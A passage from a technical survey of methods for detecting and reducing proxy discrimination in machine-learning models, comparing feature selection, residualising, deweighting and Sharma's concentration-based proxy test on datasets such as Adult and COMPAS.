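Tschantz considers the first condition too weak on its own, because almost any two interesting variables are at least slightly correlated. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but it seems odd to call it a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell disease. The correlation also depends on the population. It might be absent worldwide but strong in the United States, or absent in Georgia but strong in Atlanta.

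The last condition comes closest to separating a harmful proxy from an informative feature. Tschantz traces it to the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, who use "proxy discrimination" only for cases where a feature is useful at least partly because of its link to the protected group. A pure proxy is no longer correlated with the label once the sensitive attribute S is known, but S still predicts the label when the proxy is known.

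Marital status in Adult shows almost the reverse pattern. Its correlation with income is 0.44, and still about 0.40 after subtracting from both variables what sex predicts linearly. The correlation between sex and income falls from 0.21 to about 0.03 after the same adjustment for marital status.

A related test compares a model trained with S to one trained without it. If the weight of a feature drops when S is added, the feature was standing in for S. In a linear model that predicts income from marital status alone, adding sex lowers the weight of marital status only from 0.44 to 0.43. A pure proxy that had the same correlation with sex (0.43) would have a weight of 0.09 before sex is added and zero afterwards.

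This test can give misleading results when two features are near-copies of each other. In Tschantz's example, ridge regression keeps weights small and therefore splits them equally between two identical features. Each feature then appears to be a proxy for the other, and only domain knowledge can show which one is.

By the strict definition, marital status is an informative feature and not a proxy for sex, yet a linear model that uses it reproduces almost the entire income gap between men and women. An informative feature can therefore be the main source of the disparity. The strict test shows why a feature predicts the label, but a developer who cares about the demographic parity gap still has to decide whether that reason is acceptable. Tschantz doubts that the concept of proxy discrimination can separate permitted features from prohibited ones, and regards it as a name for a cluster of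 related concerns.

### Selecting features without judging them

A developer can also skip the question of *why* a feature is harmful and just measure what happens when the model uses it. Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, choose the features that maximise

$$\text{accuracy}-w\times\text{unfairness}$$

where w is an "unfairness weight" that the developer sets. Belitz and colleagues used AUC as the measure of accuracy, six definitions of unfairness, and weights from 0 to 4. They tried the method with three types of classifier on four datasets, one of them simulated. Raising the weight reduced unfairness in most combinations and made the method less likely to select sensitive features. Accuracy fell too, roughly in proportion. In the few combinations where unfairness was low from the start, the weight made no difference to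 either.

*Fair Feature Subset Selection using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2022) searches for a range of feature sets in which none is both fairer and more accurate than another. The developer then chooses one of them, instead of setting the weight in advance.

Measuring whole models takes account of features that cancel each other out, provided the search tries them together. In the earlier example, hours and schooling shift predictions in opposite directions. With explained variance as the measure of accuracy, covariance with sex as the measure of unfairness and w = 2, the scores are:

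| Features | Accuracy − 2 × unfairness |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Hours | 0.25 − 2 × 0.20 = −0.15 |
| Schooling | 0.09 − 2 × 0.15 = −0.21 |
| Both | 0.34 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.24 |

Using both features is best, but a search that adds one feature at a time and stops when no single addition raises the score would select nothing.

Ling and colleagues propose a causal method called FairCFS. They object that whether SeqSel keeps a feature can depend on which features are chosen as admissible, and that there are no clear criteria for this choice. FairCFS instead uses *Markov blankets*. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable helps to predict the variable. FairCFS considers only features in the label's blanket, and keeps those that are independent of S given some or all of the features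 in the blanket of S.

Ling and colleagues compared the three methods on seven datasets. The table shows the results for logistic regression on four of them, with age as the sensitive attribute in the German data and sex in the others:

| | Belitz and colleagues: accuracy | Parity gap | SeqSel: accuracy | Parity gap | FairCFS: accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 69.9% | 0.116 | 69.8% | 0.072 | 69.8% | 0.012 |
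| COMPAS | 67.9% | 0.242 | 63.0% | 0.104 | 57.2% | 0.035 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 79.7% | 0.031 | 77.9% | 0 | 77.9% | 0 |
| Student performance (Portuguese) | 86.9% | 0.091 | 87.5% | 0.094 | 92.8% | 0.057 |

FairCFS had the smallest gap, or tied for it, on all four datasets. Ling and colleagues overstate its accuracy when they call it comparable to that of other methods. On COMPAS it was nearly 11 percentage points less accurate than the method of Belitz and colleagues. On the Taiwanese data, SeqSel and FairCFS both had a gap of exactly zero and an accuracy of 77.9%, which is the share of customers who did not default. This suggests that both models predicted "no default" for everyone, which treats men and women alike but is useless to a lender.

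The students' results are better, though that dataset has only 649 records. Independence tests are unreliable in small samples, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge.

### Should the model keep a proxy that doesn't predict the label?

Consider a feature that reveals S but adds nothing to predictions of the label. The "duration" feature in COMPAS is close to this. The methods disagree about what to do with it:

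| Method | Treatment |
|---|---|
| FairRF | Gives it the largest penalty weight |
| SeqSel and GrpSel | Keep it |
| Discrimination coefficient | Is zero, so counts it as harmless |
| FairCFS | Drops it as useless for prediction |

SeqSel keeps the feature because of an argument about ideal classifiers. If a feature X is independent of the label given the features already kept, then

$$P(Y\mid\text{kept features},X)=P(Y\mid\text{kept features})$$

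The best possible prediction of the label therefore ignores X, so X carries no information about S into the predictions. Galhotra and colleagues state that phase two, unlike phase one, depends on an optimal classifier.

Real classifiers may not meet this condition. In their experiments, the trained classifiers gave non-zero importance to several of the features that phase two had kept. Galhotra and colleagues see this as an advantage because the features may improve predictions in practice. But a feature that is independent of the label, given the other features, can't improve an optimal model. If a classifier uses such a feature, either the independence test missed a real relationship or the classifier isn't optimal. In both cases, information about S can reach the predictions.

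The invented university shows how this happens. Add a hobby that 80% of the men and 20% of the women have, and that has no connection with department or admission except through sex. Given the department, the hobby is independent of admission, so SeqSel keeps it. An optimal model would give it a weight of zero, but actual models might not:

- **Ordinary linear regression** on the 200 applicants would typically give the hobby a weight of about 0.07 in one direction or the other, purely by chance (with all variables standardised). Men and women in the same department would then have predicted chances of admission that differ by about four percentage points. With 20,000 applicants, the difference would shrink to about 0.4 points.
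- **A decision tree** that splits each department by hobby would do worse. In department 1, 68 applicants have the hobby and 32 don't, and the admission rates of two such groups typically differ by about 10 points by chance. The tree would treat this difference as real, which would separate the average predictions for men and women in that department by about six points.
- **Ridge regression** makes an error that more data would not remove. With a penalty of 0.5 times the sum of the squared weights, the weight of department falls from 0.41 to 0.26. The hobby gets a weight of 0.03, because it supplies some of the information that the model no longer takes from department. Men's predicted chances are then about two points higher than those of women in the same department, however many applicants there are.

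The first two errors could favour either group, but the third always favours men, because it copies the overall difference in admission rates into each department.

A fairness penalty can undermine SeqSel's argument by changing which model is optimal. In the hiring simulation by Lipton and colleagues, SeqSel would keep hair length if experience were admissible, and an ordinary model would ignore it. But the fairness method gave applicants with long hair higher scores, because that was the best way to combine accuracy with a low correlation between its predictions and sex.

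FairRF has a different weakness. Penalising "duration" achieves little, and because the weights must add up to 1, it leaves less weight for features that carry much more information about race. A feature can also correlate with the label on its own but add nothing to the prediction once the other features are known. For example, the hobby has a correlation of about 0.15 with admission because men more often apply to the less selective department. A strong penalty on the hobby would therefore also tend to reduce the model's use of department, even if department is admissible.

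Dropping the feature, as FairCFS does, seems the best choice in most cases. If the feature doesn't improve predictions, removing it doesn't hurt accuracy, and no later change to the training method can make the model discriminate through it. The developer should first retrain the model without the feature to check this, because a feature that is uncorrelated with the label can still improve predictions in combination with others. The check requires only the label, so a developer without data on S can still run it and then reserve the penalty for proxies that the model would use.

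## Removing part of a feature instead of penalising all of it

Many proxies also help to predict the label, so dropping one loses useful information, and it may not make the model fairer. *Big Data and Discrimination* reports, from simulations with real mortgage data, that restricting a lender's inputs can have little effect on disparities and can even widen pricing gaps. Several methods therefore remove or weaken only part of a feature. Some need data on S for every applicant, some only for the training records, and some not at all.

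### Subtracting the group average

*Residualising* subtracts from a feature whatever S predicts about it. When S has two values, this means subtracting the average of the person's group. Take the weekly working hours of five people:

| Person | Sex | Hours | Group average | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Woman | 30 | 32 | −2 |
| B | Woman | 34 | 32 | 2 |
| C | Man | 38 | 41 | −3 |
| D | Man | 40 | 41 | −1 |
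| E | Man | 45 | 41 | 4 |

The residuals average zero for both sexes, so their covariance with sex is zero. If the developer residualises every feature, any weighted sum of the residuals also has zero covariance with sex. A linear model trained on them therefore has no demographic parity gap in its average predictions. This works even for pairs of features that reveal sex only when a model subtracts one from the other.

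Residualising doesn't remove all the information that combinations of features carry about S. In the earlier coin-flip example, where S is 1 exactly when two features differ, neither feature correlates with S. Residualising therefore only shifts each feature by a constant, and a decision tree can still recover S exactly. A single residual can also reveal sex, since everyone in the table whose residual is more than 2.5 hours from zero is a man. Matloff and Zhang (2022), in *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML*, point out that zero correlation implies independence if the variables are jointly normal, but that real data rarely are.

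The method also discards the nine-hour difference between men's and women's average working hours. Person B works 34 hours and person D works 40, but B has the higher residual. If working hours are an admissible feature, D has grounds to complain.

Lin and Booth derive how much predictive power a linear model loses. In the simplest case, the model has one feature, and S affects the label only through that feature. If r is the feature's correlation with S, their formula reduces to

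$$R^2_{\text{after}}=(1-r^2)\,R^2_{\text{before}}$$

Marital status in Adult roughly fits this case. On its own it explains 19% of the variance in the label, and it would still explain about 16% after residualising. Dropping or fully penalising it would reduce this to zero. Residualising loses so little because it uses each person's actual sex to remove only the part of marital status that sex predicts.

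Much less remains when the groups are far apart. In one of Lin and Booth's simulations, the share of variance explained after residualising was about 0.13 when the group averages differed by 6 units, and 0.052 when they differed by 10. Without residualising, it would have been above 0.95 in both cases. (These figures fit their formula if the feature has a variance of 1 within each group, not 2 as the paper states.)

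Subtracting the whole group difference aims at demographic parity. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, subtract only the difference between people who have the same true outcome, which is closer to equal opportunity. They studied bail decisions in New York City, where the outcome is observed for only some defendants, and used the nearly random assignment of judges to deal with the missing outcomes. Their corrected algorithms removed this kind of discrimination and made more accurate predictions.

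### Residualising without data on the sensitive attribute

Ordinary residualising requires S for every applicant, because the model can't subtract a group average without knowing the group. Lin and Booth replace S with an estimate. They assume that the people in the data belong to hidden groups and that some features are distributed differently in each group. An algorithm then alternates between two steps:

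1. Using the current description of each group, calculate every person's probability of belonging to it.
2. Using these probabilities, recalculate the size of each group and the distribution of its features.

When the numbers stop changing, the developer uses the estimated probabilities to residualise all the features. For yes/no labels, a fairness penalty also limits the covariance between the predictions and the estimated groups.

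With two hidden groups and only yes/no features, the estimate requires at least three features, because with fewer the algorithm has more unknowns than observable facts. With one normally distributed feature and two equally large groups, the algorithm can assign 95% of people correctly only if the group averages are at least 3.3 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85 between the feature and S. Even then, the hidden groups may be, say, married and unmarried people instead of men and women.

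The developer also has to choose which features to use to estimate the groups. Lin and Booth try each candidate feature, or small set of features, in turn. For numerical labels, they choose the candidate whose final predictions correlate most strongly with the label. For yes/no labels, they favour candidates that give a small gap between the estimated groups' average labels. So the first rule selects for accuracy and the second for fairness, but neither tests whether the estimated groups match S. An estimate that divided people at random would produce a small gap and lose little accuracy, so it could do well under both rules.

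For Adult, they estimated sex from the same three features Zhao and colleagues had chosen. The estimates predicted actual sex with an AUC of 0.70. For race in COMPAS, the AUC was 0.62. The table compares the final models with two of the earlier alternatives. The *equalised odds gap* is the larger of the equal opportunity gap and the same difference among people whose label is negative.

| | Plain model | Related features dropped | S penalised | Lin and Booth |
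|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult**: accuracy | 85.6% | 80.1% | 84.5% | 83.7% |
| Equalised odds gap | 0.046 | 0.124 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.089 | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| **COMPAS**: accuracy | 68.1% | 59.5% | 67.4% | 67.8% |
| Equalised odds gap | 0.242 | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.130 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.171 | 0.185 | 0.122 | 0.132 |

The method was much more accurate than dropping the features and about as fair as penalising S itself, a surprisingly good result for such weak estimates of S. However, the paper defines its version of the demographic parity gap using the *estimated* groups, so if the results follow that definition, the gap between actual men and women could be larger. The figures in the first three columns are also identical to those of Zhao and colleagues, who measured the equal opportunity gap, so the equalised odds figures may not be fully comparable.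 Accuracy on Adult varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points over five random splits. The remaining gap on Adult is described in the text as near zero, a reduction of about 50%, but the reduction in the figures is 35%.

How much accuracy a model loses depends on which features are most predictive. In simulations with three yes/no features, Lin and Booth first made a strong proxy for the group the most important predictor. The error rate rose from about 10% to 30% as they increased the penalty. When the most important predictor was unrelated to the group, the error rate stayed between about 18% and 25%.

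### Stopping a feature from standing in for the sensitive attribute

A less drastic approach removes only the weight that a feature gains by standing in for S. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) train the model with S as an input, then set S to the population average for everyone when making predictions. The developer needs S for the training records but not for the people the model assesses.

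The reasoning comes from the formula for omitted-variable bias. Suppose income depends on experience x with weight b, and on S with weight c. If the developer leaves out S, the weight of experience becomes

$$b+c\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,S)}{\mathrm{var}(x)}$$

The second term is the proxy effect. Suppose experience has a standard deviation of 1 and a covariance of 0.2 with being male. Each extra unit of experience adds $10,000 to income, and men earn $15,000 more than women with the same experience. A model that doesn't use sex as a feature gives experience a weight of 10,000 + 15,000 × 0.2 = $13,000, $3,000 of which is due to sex.

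The men in this example have 0.8 units more experience than the women on average. If income has a standard deviation of about $22,400, the options compare as follows:

| Model | Weight of experience | Gap between men's and women's average predictions | Share of income variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and sex | $10,000 | $23,000 | 43% |
| Experience only | $13,000 | $10,400 | 34% |
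| Pope and Sydnor | $10,000 | $8,000 | 32% |
| Residualised experience | $10,000 | $0 | 17% |
| Experience dropped | – | $0 | 0% |

Pope and Sydnor's method loses very little accuracy, but it leaves most of the gap between men and women, because men's greater experience still raises their predictions. The remaining gap is acceptable only if experience is admissible. In the Adult dataset, the method barely changes the role of marital status, because the weight on marital status hardly falls when sex is added to the model.

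Pope and Sydnor tested the method on data from a US system that profiles unemployed workers for re-employment services. They report that it can eliminate proxy effects while keeping accuracy that a model would lose without the contentious features.

In a linear model, the method also works for combinations of features, since none of them can gain weight as a proxy for S when S is already an input. This is less certain for other models. For example, a decision tree trained on both sex and relationship might split on "Husband" and ignore sex, so setting sex to its average would not change the predictions.

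Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, apply the same idea to decisions about whom to detain before trial in New York City. They argue that dropping every input correlated with race would be unworkable, because nearly all inputs are. Their first algorithm uses race in training but not in prediction. Their second learns its weights from white defendants only and applies them to everyone. Both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms.

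Prince and Schwarcz list a similar approach among possible rules against proxy discrimination. Firms would have to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables. They also propose making firms collect and disclose data on protected groups, which this approach would need for training.

### Turning down chosen features by hand

Matloff and Zhang's method, *explicit deweighting*, lets the developer decide how much influence each suspected proxy keeps. In a linear model with weights b<sub>j</sub>, training minimises

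$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2+\sum_{j}\delta_j\,b_j^2$$

where δ<sub>j</sub> is zero for ordinary features and positive for suspected proxies. For a standardised feature that is uncorrelated with the others, this multiplies the weight by n/(n + δ<sub>j</sub>). With 19,000 training records, a δ of 625 reduces the weight by only 3%, while a δ of 15,625 reduces it by 45%.

The penalty applies to the feature's weight, not to its covariance with the predictions. At its strongest, it is therefore equivalent to dropping the feature, and other features can replace it as proxies for the sensitive attribute.

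Matloff and Zhang extend the idea to other models. In a random forest, the developer lowers the chance that a tree considers the feature when it splits the data. In a nearest-neighbours model, which bases each prediction on the most similar records, the developer gives the feature less weight when measuring similarity.

One test predicted the wages of 20,090 programmers and engineers in Silicon Valley from census data. Matloff and Zhang turned down occupation, because men were three times as likely as women to have the best-paid of the six occupations. In COMPAS, they turned down the existing risk score, sex, age and the number of earlier offences. In data on mortgage applications in Boston, where the model predicted refusals, they turned down a single feature, "loan_val". For the last two datasets, S was race, and a factor of 1 means no deweighting:

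| Data and model | Setting | Prediction error | Squared correlation with group probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, linear model | δ = 1 | $25,631 | 0.22 |
| | δ = 625 | $25,524 | 0.21 |
| | δ = 15,625 | $25,671 | 0.15 |
| COMPAS, random forest | Factor 1 | 21.5% | 0.31 |
| | Factor 0.2 | 21.3% | 0.28 |
| | Factor 0.01 | 22.0% | 0.22 |
| Mortgages, nearest neighbours | Factor 1 | 9.5% | 0.060 |
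| | Factor 0.2 | 11.9% | 0.031 |
| | Factor 0.01 | 32.5% | 0.024 |
| Mortgages, random forest | Factor 1 | 9.4% | 0.070 |
| | Factor 0.3 | 9.2% | 0.043 |

The last column shows the correlation between the predictions and each person's *probability* of belonging to the group, estimated from the features. This correlation is higher than the correlation with S itself.

Moderate deweighting reduced accuracy very little, except in the nearest-neighbours model. Matloff and Zhang describe the effect on that model as small down to a factor of 0.2, but its errors had already risen by a quarter by then. Correlation also fell only modestly. In COMPAS, the four deweighted features had almost no chance of being used at a factor of 0.01, yet 70% of the original squared correlation remained, presumably because other features carried similar information. The paper doesn't compare deweighting with dropping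 the features outright.

Training requires no data on S if domain knowledge identifies the proxies. Choosing how much to reduce their influence is harder without S, because the developer can't measure the resulting correlation. Matloff and Zhang used S to make this choice and to find the proxies in COMPAS and the mortgage data.

### Flagging a feature for its most revealing values

Sharma proposes a test for proxies and a way to adjust the features that fail it. He works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

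The test divides a feature into regions, such as ten equal bands of a numerical feature or the separate values of a categorical one. It flags the feature if the share of group members in any region reaches a threshold T. This detects local concentrations of group members that a correlation averages out.

A fixed threshold would treat groups of different sizes unequally. To reach a 95% share in some region, a group that makes up half the population has to be 19 times as likely as everyone else to fall in that region. A group that makes up 3% of the population would have to be about 614 times as likely. Sharma therefore fixes this ratio, called the *Bayes factor* B, and calculates the threshold from the group's share of the population, π:

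$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

With B = 19, the threshold is 0.95 for a group of 50% and 0.37 for a group of 3%. These are some of the results for Adult:

| Value | Group tested | Group's share of all records | Threshold | Group's share among people with this value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Husband" | Men | 66.8% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Married, civilian spouse | Men | 66.8% | 97.5% | 88.9% |
| "Wife" | Women | 33.2% | 90.4% | 99.9% |
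| Private household service | Women | 33.2% | 90.4% | 94.2% |
| Born in Jamaica | Black | 9.6% | 66.8% | 92.5% |
| Born in the Dominican Republic | Other race | 0.8% | 13.7% | 20.4% |

The test flags every value in the table except being married. Work in private households has a correlation of only 0.09 with sex, so a ranking by correlation would miss it. Being born in the Dominican Republic counts as a proxy even though only one in five people born there are in the group, because the group is so rare among people born elsewhere.

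Marital status has a large effect on the demographic parity gap, but it passes the test because being married multiplies the odds of being male by only about four. The test detects features that identify people's groups, which are not necessarily the features that cause the largest disparities.

Developers need S, or an estimate of it, to run the test. Estimates make the concentrations look weaker. If an estimator gives every member a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, a region where 95% of people are members appears to have only 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, using the estimator's average scores for members and non-members in a sample where S is known. This correction fails if the estimator also uses the feature as an input, as it does with postcode when lenders estimate race from addresses.

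### Grading features by risk

Lenders who keep green, yellow and red lists could use such a threshold to make their grading more consistent. Black and colleagues found that firms test for discrimination in widely varying ways, and Sharma quotes a comment from their interviews that regulators provide no concrete metrics. He suggests setting two values of B to divide features into low, medium and high risk.

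Choosing these values still requires judgement. Sharma suggests choosing them by reference to features that reviewers already accept. Credit scores, for example, differ clearly between groups, but lenders generally consider them acceptable.

Sharma rejects definitions of a proxy that depend on the label. Under the Federal Reserve's definition, a feature is a proxy only if it is associated with the group and predicts the outcome *solely* through that association. Sharma objects that the same feature could then be a proxy in one prediction task and not in another. A feature could also identify the group almost perfectly and still not count as a proxy, as long as it had some predictive power of its own. "Husband" could be such a feature, since married people have higher incomes for reasons other than sex.

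*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) cites another definition that takes account of the outcome. Under this definition, a proxy is illegitimate if it still correlates significantly with race after the lender has removed the part explained by fundamental credit risk. This reverses the order of residualising, because the lender removes creditworthiness from the feature instead of race. The test is difficult to apply because the lender cannot observe fundamental credit risk directly.

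Sharma's objection is persuasive if the concern is that a model can identify someone's group and treat them differently because of it. Leaving out the label also protects the test from label bias. But the label helps to show why a model uses a feature, which lenders eventually have to consider. They accept credit scores despite the differences between groups because the scores predict repayment. Using credit scores to set B therefore makes the decision depend on predictive value again.

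### Adjusting the features that fail

Instead of dropping a flagged feature, Sharma adds a correction to it. The correction g is calculated from the person's other, unflagged features:

$$x_{\text{adjusted}}=x_{\text{original}}+g(\text{other features})$$

The correction is trained to reduce the highest concentration of group members in any region, while a second term keeps the correction small. Moving one record across a boundary changes a region's concentration abruptly, which would make training difficult. Sharma therefore lets each record count partly towards several neighbouring regions and replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. The correction requires S only during training.

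He first tested this on artificial data in which a fifth of the people belonged to the group. The three strongest proxies had peak concentrations of 0.83 to 0.95, at or above the threshold of 0.83. A neural network reduced the peaks to 0.40–0.45, and a set of decision trees to 0.24–0.28. When the proxies were strong predictors of the label, the adjusted features kept 68% to 90% of the AUC that dropping the proxies would have lost.

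The test on real data used education in the California census data, where having no high-school diploma was associated with the racial category "some other race". About 12% of the people were in this category:

| Version of education | Highest concentration of the group | AUC gained compared with dropping |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted by a neural network | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
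| Adjusted by decision trees | 0.154 | 0.0077 |
| Random noise added | 0.256 | 0.0011 |
| Dropped | 0.114 | 0 |

Both adjusters kept about three quarters of the gain in AUC, while random noise lost most of it and barely reduced the concentration. But education was a mild proxy even before adjustment. Sharma set B to 3 for this test. With the B of 19 he used for Adult, the threshold would have been 0.72 and education would have passed easily.

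A more serious limitation is that the adjustment is reversible. The final model receives both the adjusted feature and the other features used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model can learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original feature exactly. Together, the inputs therefore contain as much information about S as before, even though the adjusted feature alone contains less. This may help explain why the adjustment preserves more accuracy than random noise, which no model can subtract.

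Sharma acknowledges that the framework addresses only what each feature reveals on its own, and that several features can each pass the test but together identify the group. He leaves that risk to lenders' separate checks for unequal outcomes. A lender who uses adjusted features therefore still has to measure the gap between groups in the final model's decisions.
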